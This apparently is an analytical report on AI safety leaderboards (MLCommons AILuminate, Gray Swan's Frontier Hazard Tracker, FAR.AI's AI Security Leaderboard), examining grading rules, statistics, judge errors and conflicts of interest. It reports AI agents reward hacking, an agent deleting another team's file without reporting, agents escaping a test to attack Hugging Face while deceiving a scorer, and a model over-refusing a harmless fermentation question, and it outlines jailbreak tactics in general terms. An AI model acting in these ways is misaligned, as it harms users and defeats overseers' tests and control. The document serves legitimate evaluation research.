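| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without output moderation |
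| Poor | 3 times or more | OLMo 7B |

Suppose a model gives violating answers to 360 of the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 3%. If the two best small open models have violation rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, the reference is the higher rate, 2.5%. The model's ratio to the reference is 3/2.5, or 1.2, so it gets a Good. If the best small models a year later have rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, the ratio rises to 3/1.2, or 2.5, and the same model with the same answers gets a Fair.

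One more small open model could lower the grades of models that haven't changed. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, has a published grade of Very Good, which means its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. If another small open model matched Gemma's rate, the reference would fall to that rate. Gemma would then drop to Good, and any model that had matched the old reference would drop from Good to Fair or lower.

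Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and see this as a way to raise expectations. A changing reference makes sense for a ranking meant to encourage progress, but it also means that "at least Good" is not a fixed requirement in a contract. A buyer would do better to specify a maximum violation rate for the hazards that matter. The grade is also too coarse for choosing between similar suppliers, because one model graded Good can have almost three times the violation rate of another.

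Grades for single hazards are less precise than the overall grade. If 3% of responses are violations, the simple 95% confidence interval is 2.7% to 3.3% for 12,000 prompts but 1.9% to 4.1% for the 1,000 prompts on one hazard. With a reference rate of 2.5%, the wider interval extends from Good into Fair, even before accounting for judge error.

The researchers argue that comparing models with a reference greatly reduces the effect of judge error, since the judges are biased against the reference too. This only partly works, because false alarms add to both rates rather than multiplying them. Suppose the reference really violates the standard 1% of the time and another model 4%, and the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of harmless answers. The recorded rates are about 4.0% and 6.9%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.7, and a model that should get a Poor gets a Fair. With the same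 judges, a flawless model would have a recorded violation rate of 3% and could not get an Excellent.

### How jailbreaks lowered the grades

The prompts in AILuminate v1.0 include simple tricks, such as a user claiming to be a safety researcher, but no expert attacks. MLCommons released a draft (v0.5) of a separate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight models, which they don't name, in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*. They gave each model 1,200 practice prompts, first in their original form and then rewritten with each of a set of jailbreak tactics, including role-play, encoded text and switching languages.

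The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. Of the 39 models, 35 got a lower grade, 29 of them by one step and six by two. Five of those six fell from Good to Poor. No model got a grade above Good under attack. The share of safe answers fell most on hate, by 26 points, and least on sexual content, by 6 points, though sexual content already had the lowest score. In a smaller test of five models that also read images, the average fell from 83% to 58%.

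The bar for a "Good" grade was fairly low in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The cut-offs imply a reference violation rate of about 15.4%, so a model could get a Good with violations recorded in up to 23% of its answers. The average model's violation rate was 1.3 times the reference rate before the attacks, which is a Good, and 2.6 times after them, which is a Fair.

The jailbreak benchmark uses a new judge, a single language model with detailed instructions, and its errors may account for part of the drop. On 921 test items altered with the attacks, it missed 17.1% of violations and flagged 29.7% of harmless answers as violations. If those rates applied to every model, even a flawless one would have a recorded violation rate of 29.7%. But two models rated Very Good on the plain prompts were still rated Good under attack, so their recorded rates were no higher than about 23%. The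 judge's error rate must differ between models, so no single correction can fix the published scores. The average recorded rate on plain prompts, 20%, is also below 29.7%. If the judge raises more false alarms when a prompt contains an attack, the true drop in safety is smaller than the recorded 20 points.

Other features of the test make models look safer than they would be against a determined attacker. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, so weak tactics dilute strong ones, whereas a real attacker can keep using whatever works. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the target model and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once. MLCommons also says in its FAQ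 that the judge's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

Stanford HAI reports the Good and Very Good grades of several frontier models next to the finding that all models became less safe under attack. The second finding comes from the anonymous open-weight group and does not cover closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but readers could conclude that MLCommons jailbroke the same frontier models.

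### Who pays and who decides

MLCommons is a nonprofit in the US tax category for trade associations. Its *Join Our Community* page calls it "member-funded" and says paid membership comes with voting rights. It has more than 125 members, according to its *Our Members* page, and academics, individuals and small startups can join for free. Its *Get Involved* page lists an observer membership for large nonprofits and government bodies at $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Observers cannot vote, so a public agency could pay that much and still have less formal power than a voting company.

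The board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard was elected to an academic seat (Kanter, 2024, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*). Board member Carole-Jean Wu is also a director at Meta (USENIX, *Carole-Jean Wu*). Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons and one of the three chairs of the AILuminate project, works at Google.

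The working group that designed AILuminate was open to anyone and made decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. For the first results, MLCommons picked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the developers of greatest public interest, added Mistral for its planned French version, and used OLMo as a control. Sponsors of the project could choose to have their models included. A sponsor that expected a bad grade could therefore stay out of the table, so readers can't infer anything about a model's safety from its absence.

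MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to state the benchmark version, declare results from retired versions obsolete, and sell the system with the same weights, system prompt and safety features that it tested. The safety features matter to buyers because both Mistral models got a Good with output moderation and a Fair without it. Developers also may not tune a model to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, and it can ban a system permanently.

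### The case for and against developer membership

Developers can provide engineers to build the test and knowledge of how their models fail. They are also more likely to use a benchmark before release if they helped design it. If developers, buyers and auditors agree on what counts as a privacy violation, they can discuss results using the same definition. MLCommons compares its work to crash-test ratings, which it credits with raising the market share of five-star cars from almost nothing to more than 86% in one large market. This example supports public ratings in general more than it supports ratings whose rules the rated companies help to write.

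The main objection is that members can influence which hazards count and where the thresholds lie. MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* favours "grudging consensus over 51/49 votes", especially for big decisions. This prevents a narrow majority from imposing a rule, but it also lets a few determined companies delay one that would hurt them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the development process had no public comment period.

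The grades show no obvious favouritism. Both Anthropic models got a Very Good, although no contributor to the paper lists Anthropic as an employer, while both models from Meta, which had contributors, got a Good. Fifteen systems are too few to rule out a subtler effect, and the rules could still favour all developers equally. Some design choices make good grades easier to get, such as accepting any advice that has a disclaimer and guaranteeing that at least two small open models get a Good or better. The strict threshold for Excellent and the judges' bias towards finding violations work against developers.

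The anonymous results in the jailbreak benchmark are more of a problem for buyers. While a benchmark is in development, MLCommons tests only open-weight models and withholds their names, which is defensible when the judge makes so many mistakes. It planned to release v1.0, with named results and a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 its website still listed v0.5 as a draft. Until v1.0 comes out, buyers cannot use the benchmark to exclude a supplier whose model did badly.

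### Languages, standards and a planned risk label

The English version of the safety benchmark was still v1.0 in mid-2026. MLCommons added French with v1.1 in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025) and promised Chinese and Hindi for later that year (TechBullion, *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*). Hindi was still in development in June 2026, and a single MLCommons page described Chinese both as part of the benchmark and as in development. A city whose residents write in a language the benchmark doesn't cover, such as Dutch, would have to do its own testing.

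MLCommons reports that two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, though this does not oblige anyone to use them. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to benchmark and attack-test generative AI. Singapore proposed that standard, and an international committee considered it in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO lists it as under development. A regulator that later adopts the standard should bear in mind that a publisher of benchmarks helped define what a good benchmark is.

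The most direct link to procurement is the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to turn benchmark results into a risk label for non-specialists, and encourages organisations to start using AILuminate benchmarks and labels when they assess vendors. The announcement names no buyer that requires the label.

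The programme will also offer developers practice tests to guide tuning and official tests for verified results. Practice tests can help a developer find real faults before release, but they also let it adjust a model repeatedly until the score improves. According to the v1.0 questionnaire, MLCommons had not adopted a tight limit on how many evaluations a developer may run. A buyer who receives a label should therefore ask how many practice tests came before the official one, and whether the practice and official prompts came from the same pool.

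## The Frontier Hazard Tracker: small samples and commercial ties

Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection contest with 464 participants, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. This model leaderboard covers both chatbots and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. Like MLCommons, Gray Swan hides its test items, but it is a single company that writes and runs the tests and also sells security services to many of the developers it ranks.

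On the home page of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and promises to test each new release and publish every result. Coverage is uneven. The benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons include 54 models each, but the one on reward hacking includes only 20. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a buyer can compare the two on eight tests at most.

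Gray Swan gets attacks for its tests from Arena, a website where members of the public compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. It has held 19 contests there since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. Competitors keep inventing tricks as models improve, so their attacks should stay more realistic than a fixed list. But if competitors spend weeks on one model and never see another, their attacks will probably work better on the first, and the second will look safer than it is.

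### Results on cheating and hidden instructions

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan's benchmark also covers agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that cross a boundary they should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

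A model's score is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
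| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI holds the top four places, and the seven best models all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Four open-weight models score between 16.6% and 44.1%.

For prompt injection, Gray Swan reports how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica gives rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. If each attack succeeded independently, the best and worst rates would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Gray Swan's headline figure for the weapons benchmarks is the chance of success in one attempt, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% on biological weapons isn't comparable with Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection.

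### Why scenarios matter more than runs

Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, which isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The total number of runs may be well above 125, but that total matters less than it seems to.

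Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result, because they offer the agent the same shortcut. If an agent always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, its score is 4% whether Gray Swan runs each scenario five times or 500 times. The extra runs confirm that the agent cheats in that scenario, but they can't show how common such situations are in ordinary work. With cheating in one scenario out of 25, the Wilson 95% interval is 0.7% to 19.5%.

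A clustered standard error takes this into account by treating each scenario, rather than each run, as one observation. When every scenario has equal weight, as it does here, the formula is:

√(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² / (k(k − 1)))

Here rᵢ is the cheating rate in scenario i, r̄ is the average rate and k is the number of scenarios. For the agent that always cheats in one scenario, the clustered standard error is 4 percentage points, however many runs there are. The formula for independent trials would give 1.8 points with 125 runs and 0.2 points with 12,500, so more runs would make the published error bar more misleading.

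Most agents are probably less consistent than this one. If an agent cheats 4% of the time and two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(1 + 0.5(m − 1)) times what it would be for independent trials, where m is the number of runs per scenario.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 3.0 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 2.8 points |
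| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.5 points |

Adding 75 new scenarios to the existing 25 halves the error, while running the same 25 four times as often barely reduces it. Extra runs mainly improve the estimate of performance on those 25 scenarios, which NIST's 2026 statistical report distinguishes from the broader estimate of performance beyond them.

The effective sample may be even smaller, because the 25 scenarios share 11 simulated environments. If an agent behaves similarly across scenarios in the same environment, the analysis should treat environments as the clusters, which leaves 11 observations per model.

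### Which gaps are likely to survive

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, it implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, the same as for 140 independent runs. Gray Swan may have calculated the interval from whole scenarios, which would already account for the clustering. If it treated runs as independent, the true interval is wider. The width is compatible with either method, so buyers should ask which one Gray Swan used.

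The interval for Opus 5.5 is enough for a rough test of the other gaps. The table below shows how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The third column assumes that the Opus 5.5 interval is right and that the other models' runs were equally informative. The fourth assumes that each model cheats in as few scenarios as its score allows, which makes the standard error as large as possible. Both columns assume that the two models' results are independent.

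| Comparison | Published gap | Gap needed at Opus 5.5's precision | Gap needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 points | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 points | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 points | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 points | 6.6 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.6 points | 7.9 | 18.6 |
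| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 points | 11.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 42.9 points | 9.4 | 22.5 |

Only the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 is significant in both columns. Even in the worst case, Grok's interval runs from about 31% to 71%, so a buyer that tolerates cheating in at most a quarter of runs could exclude it on this evidence. The gaps of 7 to 11 points are probably real, but that depends on how each model's cheating is spread across scenarios. Astra's lead over Fable is not quite significant even in the more favourable column. Astra's 0.8% lies below the whole interval for Opus 5.5, but Astra's score is uncertain too, and a single cheating run in 125 would produce it.

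The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all the models cheated equally often, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly at the 95% level by chance. This is less of a problem for a buyer that decides in advance to compare two shortlisted models than for one that searches the whole table for large gaps.

Differences on the prompt injection test can be even smaller. Distinguishing Argon's 2.3% from Carbon's 2.5% would require about 45,000 trials per model, assuming the trials were independent. Both scores are clearly different from Nemotron's 94.3% with any plausible number of trials.

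### Comparing models scenario by scenario

The paired comparison that Miller advises, which compares models item by item, also works for scenarios. Suppose Model A cheats in 60% of runs in one scenario, 40% in a second and none in the others, for a score of 4%. Model B cheats in 100% and 60% of runs in the same two scenarios and 40% in a third, for a score of 8%. If the buyer treats the scores as unrelated, the margin of error for the 4-point difference is about 10.9 points.

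In a paired comparison, the buyer subtracts A's rate from B's in each scenario. The differences are 40, 20 and 40 points in three scenarios and zero in the other 22. They vary less than the original rates, and the clustered formula gives them a margin of about 4.5 points. The gap is still slightly too small to be significant. This comparison wouldn't require Gray Swan to rerun any tests.

Comparing Astra and Fable scenario by scenario might show a significant difference between them. If the correlation between their results across scenarios were 0.5, the gap needed for significance at Opus 5.5's precision would drop from 3.6 to about 2.9 points, and Astra's lead of 3.3 would be significant. But Astra's score is so low that the correlation may depend on which scenario a single cheating run happened in.

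According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for free by model and by environment. This allows a paired comparison across the 11 environments, although with so few pairs the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.2 instead of 1.96. Gray Swan could make a better comparison possible by publishing rates for each scenario under numbered labels, without revealing the scenarios.

### How the choice of scenarios affects the score

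Each scenario contributes up to 4 points to a model's score, so a decision about what counts as cheating in a single scenario can change the score by more than most of the gaps near the top. It isn't always obvious what counts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which an agent often assumed, wrongly, that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an automated judge with human reviewers on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

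Task difficulty also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use software tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The researchers suggest that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach. They also cut the cheating rate by 88% with simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a case where Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of METR tasks. The 0.8% rate is therefore specific to Gray Swan's tasks and environments, and another publisher could choose 25 reasonable scenarios and get a very different number.

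Agents may also behave differently in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Because a low score for an agent working alone may not carry over to a team, a buyer that plans to run many agents on shared work would need a test that includes teammates.

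### Gray Swan's customers

AI developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers. OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after Gray Swan started. On its website, Gray Swan offers developers private attack tests before they release a model, along with custom research.

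Developers also pay for some of the public contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a prompt injection contest in autumn 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Kahn also reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

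The closest tie is to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major model releases. A bad result for a new OpenAI model would reflect badly on the committee he leads. This doesn't show that anyone adjusted a score, and OpenAI had its own reasons to reduce cheating. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. But a losing bidder could fairly object if a public agency chose OpenAI based on this leaderboard alone.

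The results don't suggest that Gray Swan favours its customers in general. Models from xAI and Google, both customers, hold the bottom two places on reward hacking, although newer Google models lead on prompt injection. But nearly all the large developers buy from Gray Swan, so there are few non-customers to compare them with. Favouritism towards a single customer would also be hard to detect among 20 models.

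Nvidia, which sells models, has a different role because it helped define what two leaderboards measure. It developed 12 new benchmarks for the tracker with Gray Swan, bringing the total to 17, according to Fakti.bg. On the day of the launch, Nvidia also released tools for assessing risk in AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the publisher Artificial Analysis uses the list of risks released with those tools in its own safety index.

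Despite the partnership, Nvidia's Nemotron came last on prompt injection, and it was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest. This is good evidence that the partnership didn't let Nvidia hide or soften a bad result. It is weaker evidence that Nvidia had no influence on the choice of topics, because a partner can influence which hazards get a benchmark without changing any score.

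Gray Swan's products create a conflict in the other direction. It sells Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks hostile inputs and unsafe outputs. Forbes reports that Gray Swan trains both on data from Arena. High failure rates on a public leaderboard make customers more likely to buy these products, while another group of Gray Swan's customers wants low rates. The company also has investors who expect growth, and it raised $40 million in 2026 to expand its business with companies that use AI.

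One day after the launch, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is the name of a Gray Swan product, so the company now appears to be ranking its own work on a test whose items only it controls. Any improvement over the standard Nemotron may be genuine, but buyers should disregard that entry until someone outside the company has tested the model on attacks that Gray Swan didn't supply.

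### What an independence policy can prevent

Gray Swan has an independence policy for the tracker. iAfrica reports that the company says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and Faisal describes a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan also keeps a public changelog and invites readers to report errors.

Such a policy can block the most direct forms of influence if the company follows it, because a developer can't buy a place in the table by paying for the evaluation or veto a bad score. The promise to publish every result also makes selective publication easier to detect, because an outsider can check whether a newly released model is missing.

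Self-funding gives Gray Swan only limited independence, because the company earns most of its revenue from the developers it ranks. No developer pays for a particular score, but Gray Swan would suffer financially if several of them took their business elsewhere. It could avoid offending them without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier scenario, delaying an unflattering benchmark or giving a developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline case. Its staff might do so without noticing.

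A policy also can't prevent customers from learning the publisher's methods. Suppose a developer pays Gray Swan to attack a model before release and then fixes every weakness found. If the same specialists write the public scenarios, the model will probably do better on them than a model whose developer hired another firm. Part of the improvement may be real, but even if no test items leak, the score will partly reflect practice with one company's style, as it can when developers tune their models on AILuminate's practice prompts.

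A rule that Kolter takes no part in evaluating OpenAI's models would help, but his colleagues would still know whose committee had overseen the release. Only giving up one of the two positions would remove the conflict. Accounting firms had a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. In 2002 the US Congress barred them from selling many such services to listed companies they audited, instead of relying on the firms' internal policies. No comparable rule covers AI leaderboards, so buyers have to judge the conflict themselves.

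More disclosure would make that easier. For every ranked model, Gray Swan could state whether the developer bought private testing of that model, whether the same staff worked on both tests, and what share of Gray Swan's revenue comes from the developer. It could also explain what developers contributed to each benchmark. The 2 December changelog mentions a credit to Meta, a customer, on the reward-hacking test, and buyers would want to know whether Meta supplied money, scenarios or advice.

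Because the test scenarios are private, outsiders can't rerun them or check whether any favor one developer's models. A government testing body could inspect the scenarios under a confidentiality agreement and run a sample, which it would need to choose itself. The sample should include the scenarios on which the top models' results differ, since one or two of those can decide their ranking.

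## The AI Security Leaderboard: what zero failures show

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the AI Security Leaderboard, which measures how well models resist jailbreaks by people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Two of the four ranked models scored exactly zero, while Gray Swan's best scores are low but above zero. How much a zero shows depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried and what it counted as a success.

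### What FAR.AI counts

The tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) use 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that give no purpose, and half make the harmful intent plain. An attack counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it gets usable help on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain (or at least 75%, in the detailed method). The threshold is high because someone planning a real attack would have many questions and want a method that keeps working.

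This unit leaves out smaller failures, so an attack that works on half the requests in a domain adds nothing to the count. When FAR.AI made each of the 180 technical requests ten times with no attack, GPT-5.6 Sol gave usable help on one of them and still scored zero. Gray Swan, which counts single successes, reports a 1.4% break rate on chemical weapons for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra. The two results don't conflict, because they measure different things.

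FAR.AI drew 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of more than 100 million and ran them on every model. An experienced tester chose another 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail this screen about 3% of the time, so the screen loses few real successes.

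| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Wilson 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

### What none in 1,000 rules out

If a share p of the attacks in the pool works against a model, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is:

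(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n after n trials without a success. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 0.38%, because it is two-sided. At a rate of 0.3%, a pool of 100 million attacks would include 300,000 that work, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

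These limits are sound for the pool, because FAR.AI sampled it at random. They don't apply to attacks outside it.

Grok and Gemini clearly differ. Their rates are 4.5 percentage points apart (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), and a paired comparison would probably narrow that interval, since both models faced the same attacks. The gap is wider in the expert-guided results, at 77% against 46%. The attacks fall into 23 families, and attacks in the same family may succeed or fail together. Even if each family counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about 27 points, less than the 31-point gap. Gemini's interval is also entirely above the intervals of the two models with no failures.

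These counts are not enough to rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if 0.2% of the pool worked against one and 0.02% against the other, a tenfold difference, both would still score zero about 11% of the time.

Their defences seem to work differently. With no jailbreak applied, Anthropic's service blocked every harmful request before Claude generated an answer. OpenAI's service blocked most of the cyber requests but almost none of the chemical ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol then had to refuse itself. The count also doesn't penalise over-refusal. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Fable 5 treated his question about fermenting sake as a biology risk.

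### From a count to a price

FAR.AI's main measure of robustness is the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Non-specialists can understand a price more easily than a rate, and a government can compare it with what a criminal group might spend. For the two models that failed, FAR.AI divided its spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Grok's $58 implies spending of about $3,700 for 63 successes, and Gemini's $278 implies about $5,000 for 18. The prices are as uncertain as the counts. The Wilson intervals give a range of $46 to $74 for Grok and about $180 to $440 for Gemini.

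This division is impossible when the count is zero, so FAR.AI used a second method for the other two models. It assumes that an attacker tests candidate attacks one at a time, and estimates the cost by multiplying three quantities: the price of a request, the number of requests needed to test a candidate, and the number of candidates tried before one works. It also adjusts for near-duplicates. For a model with no successes, FAR.AI replaces the zero with 3, the number of successes it would expect in 1,000 attacks at a true rate of 0.3%. The attacker would then have to try about 333 candidates (1,000/3), at an estimated cost of more than $14,200.

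The 1,000 in this calculation is the number of attacks FAR.AI happened to run. With the same model and safeguards, the lower bound would have been about $1,400 if FAR.AI had stopped after 100 failures, and about $142,000 after 10,000. Grok 4.5 has the same bound as Claude in biology, where the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak against it either.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), therefore compares prices from one method with a bound from another. Under the second method, excluding biology, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The bound is 24 to 139 times these costs.

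Even this may exaggerate the gap. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 whether an attacker drops weak candidates after eight requests or tests every candidate on 103. For Grok and Gemini, dropping weak candidates early cuts the cost by a factor of five to eleven. If early dropping saved as much as the formula implies against a model that resists nearly everything, the bound would be about $14,200 × 8/103, or $1,100, which is only 2 to 11 times the cost for the other two models. The order of the models would stay the same, but a buyer shouldn't quote the hundredfold gap as a measured quantity.

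*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly describes $58 as the price of an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". In the full results, $58 is the price of an attack that works in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

Cost also depends on the developer's price list. If xAI doubled what it charges for Grok, the model would look twice as secure. The figures also cover only what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software would pay to use the model. The UK AI Security Institute measures expert time instead. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though the institute had broken every system it tested. Price changes don't affect this measure, but it varies with the expert.

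### How the judge's errors affect the ranking

FAR.AI's automated judge is GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scores each answer on compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer must pass all three tests to count as a success. Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers to check the judge, which agreed with them on 89.0%. It flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

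These figures slightly overstate how often the judge and the humans agreed. After the first round, reviewers relabelled the 84 answers on which the two had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. They didn't recheck the 516 agreements, so the review could only raise the agreement rate from its initial 86.0%.

False alarms hardly matter here, because the judge would have to make dozens of them on the same attack to create a universal jailbreak by mistake, which is extremely unlikely at a rate of 2.3%. Misses matter much more. If the average error rates applied to every attack, one that worked on 80% of requests would have a recorded rate of 62% and wouldn't count as a universal jailbreak. An attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the threshold. The judge probably misses fewer successes from strong attacks, because otherwise FAR.AI could hardly have recorded 385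 successes out of 500 against Grok. But the misses still lower the counts for the models that failed, so the real gap between them and the other two is probably wider than the published gap. The misses shouldn't affect the order of Grok and Gemini much, because the judge missed 23.0% of successes for the older Grok 4.3 and 24.7% for Gemini.

The results are harder to interpret in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would have a recorded success rate of only 67%. These misses may explain part of the apparent strength of all four models in biology. Some of the strength is certainly real, because the developers' services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests to Grok and Gemini.

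The check reveals least about the models with no recorded failures. FAR.AI used the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for this part. In the first round, human labellers marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes and the judge rejected all five, but reviewers later sided with the judge. That left no real successes among the two models' 200 answers, so the judge had none to miss. Its miss rate for these developers' models therefore remains unknown, and a high miss rate would make a score of zero more misleading than any other score.

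### Fixed attacks on four developers' models

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. It left out adaptive attacks, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that his team still finds universal jailbreaks in the leading models, though this takes on the order of weeks. Anthropic runs a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, one of the two models that scored zero.

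The leaderboard launched with closed models from four American developers. FAR.AI left out open-weight models while it developed a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

The test conditions also differed slightly. FAR.AI screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting put the two models that did best at a disadvantage.

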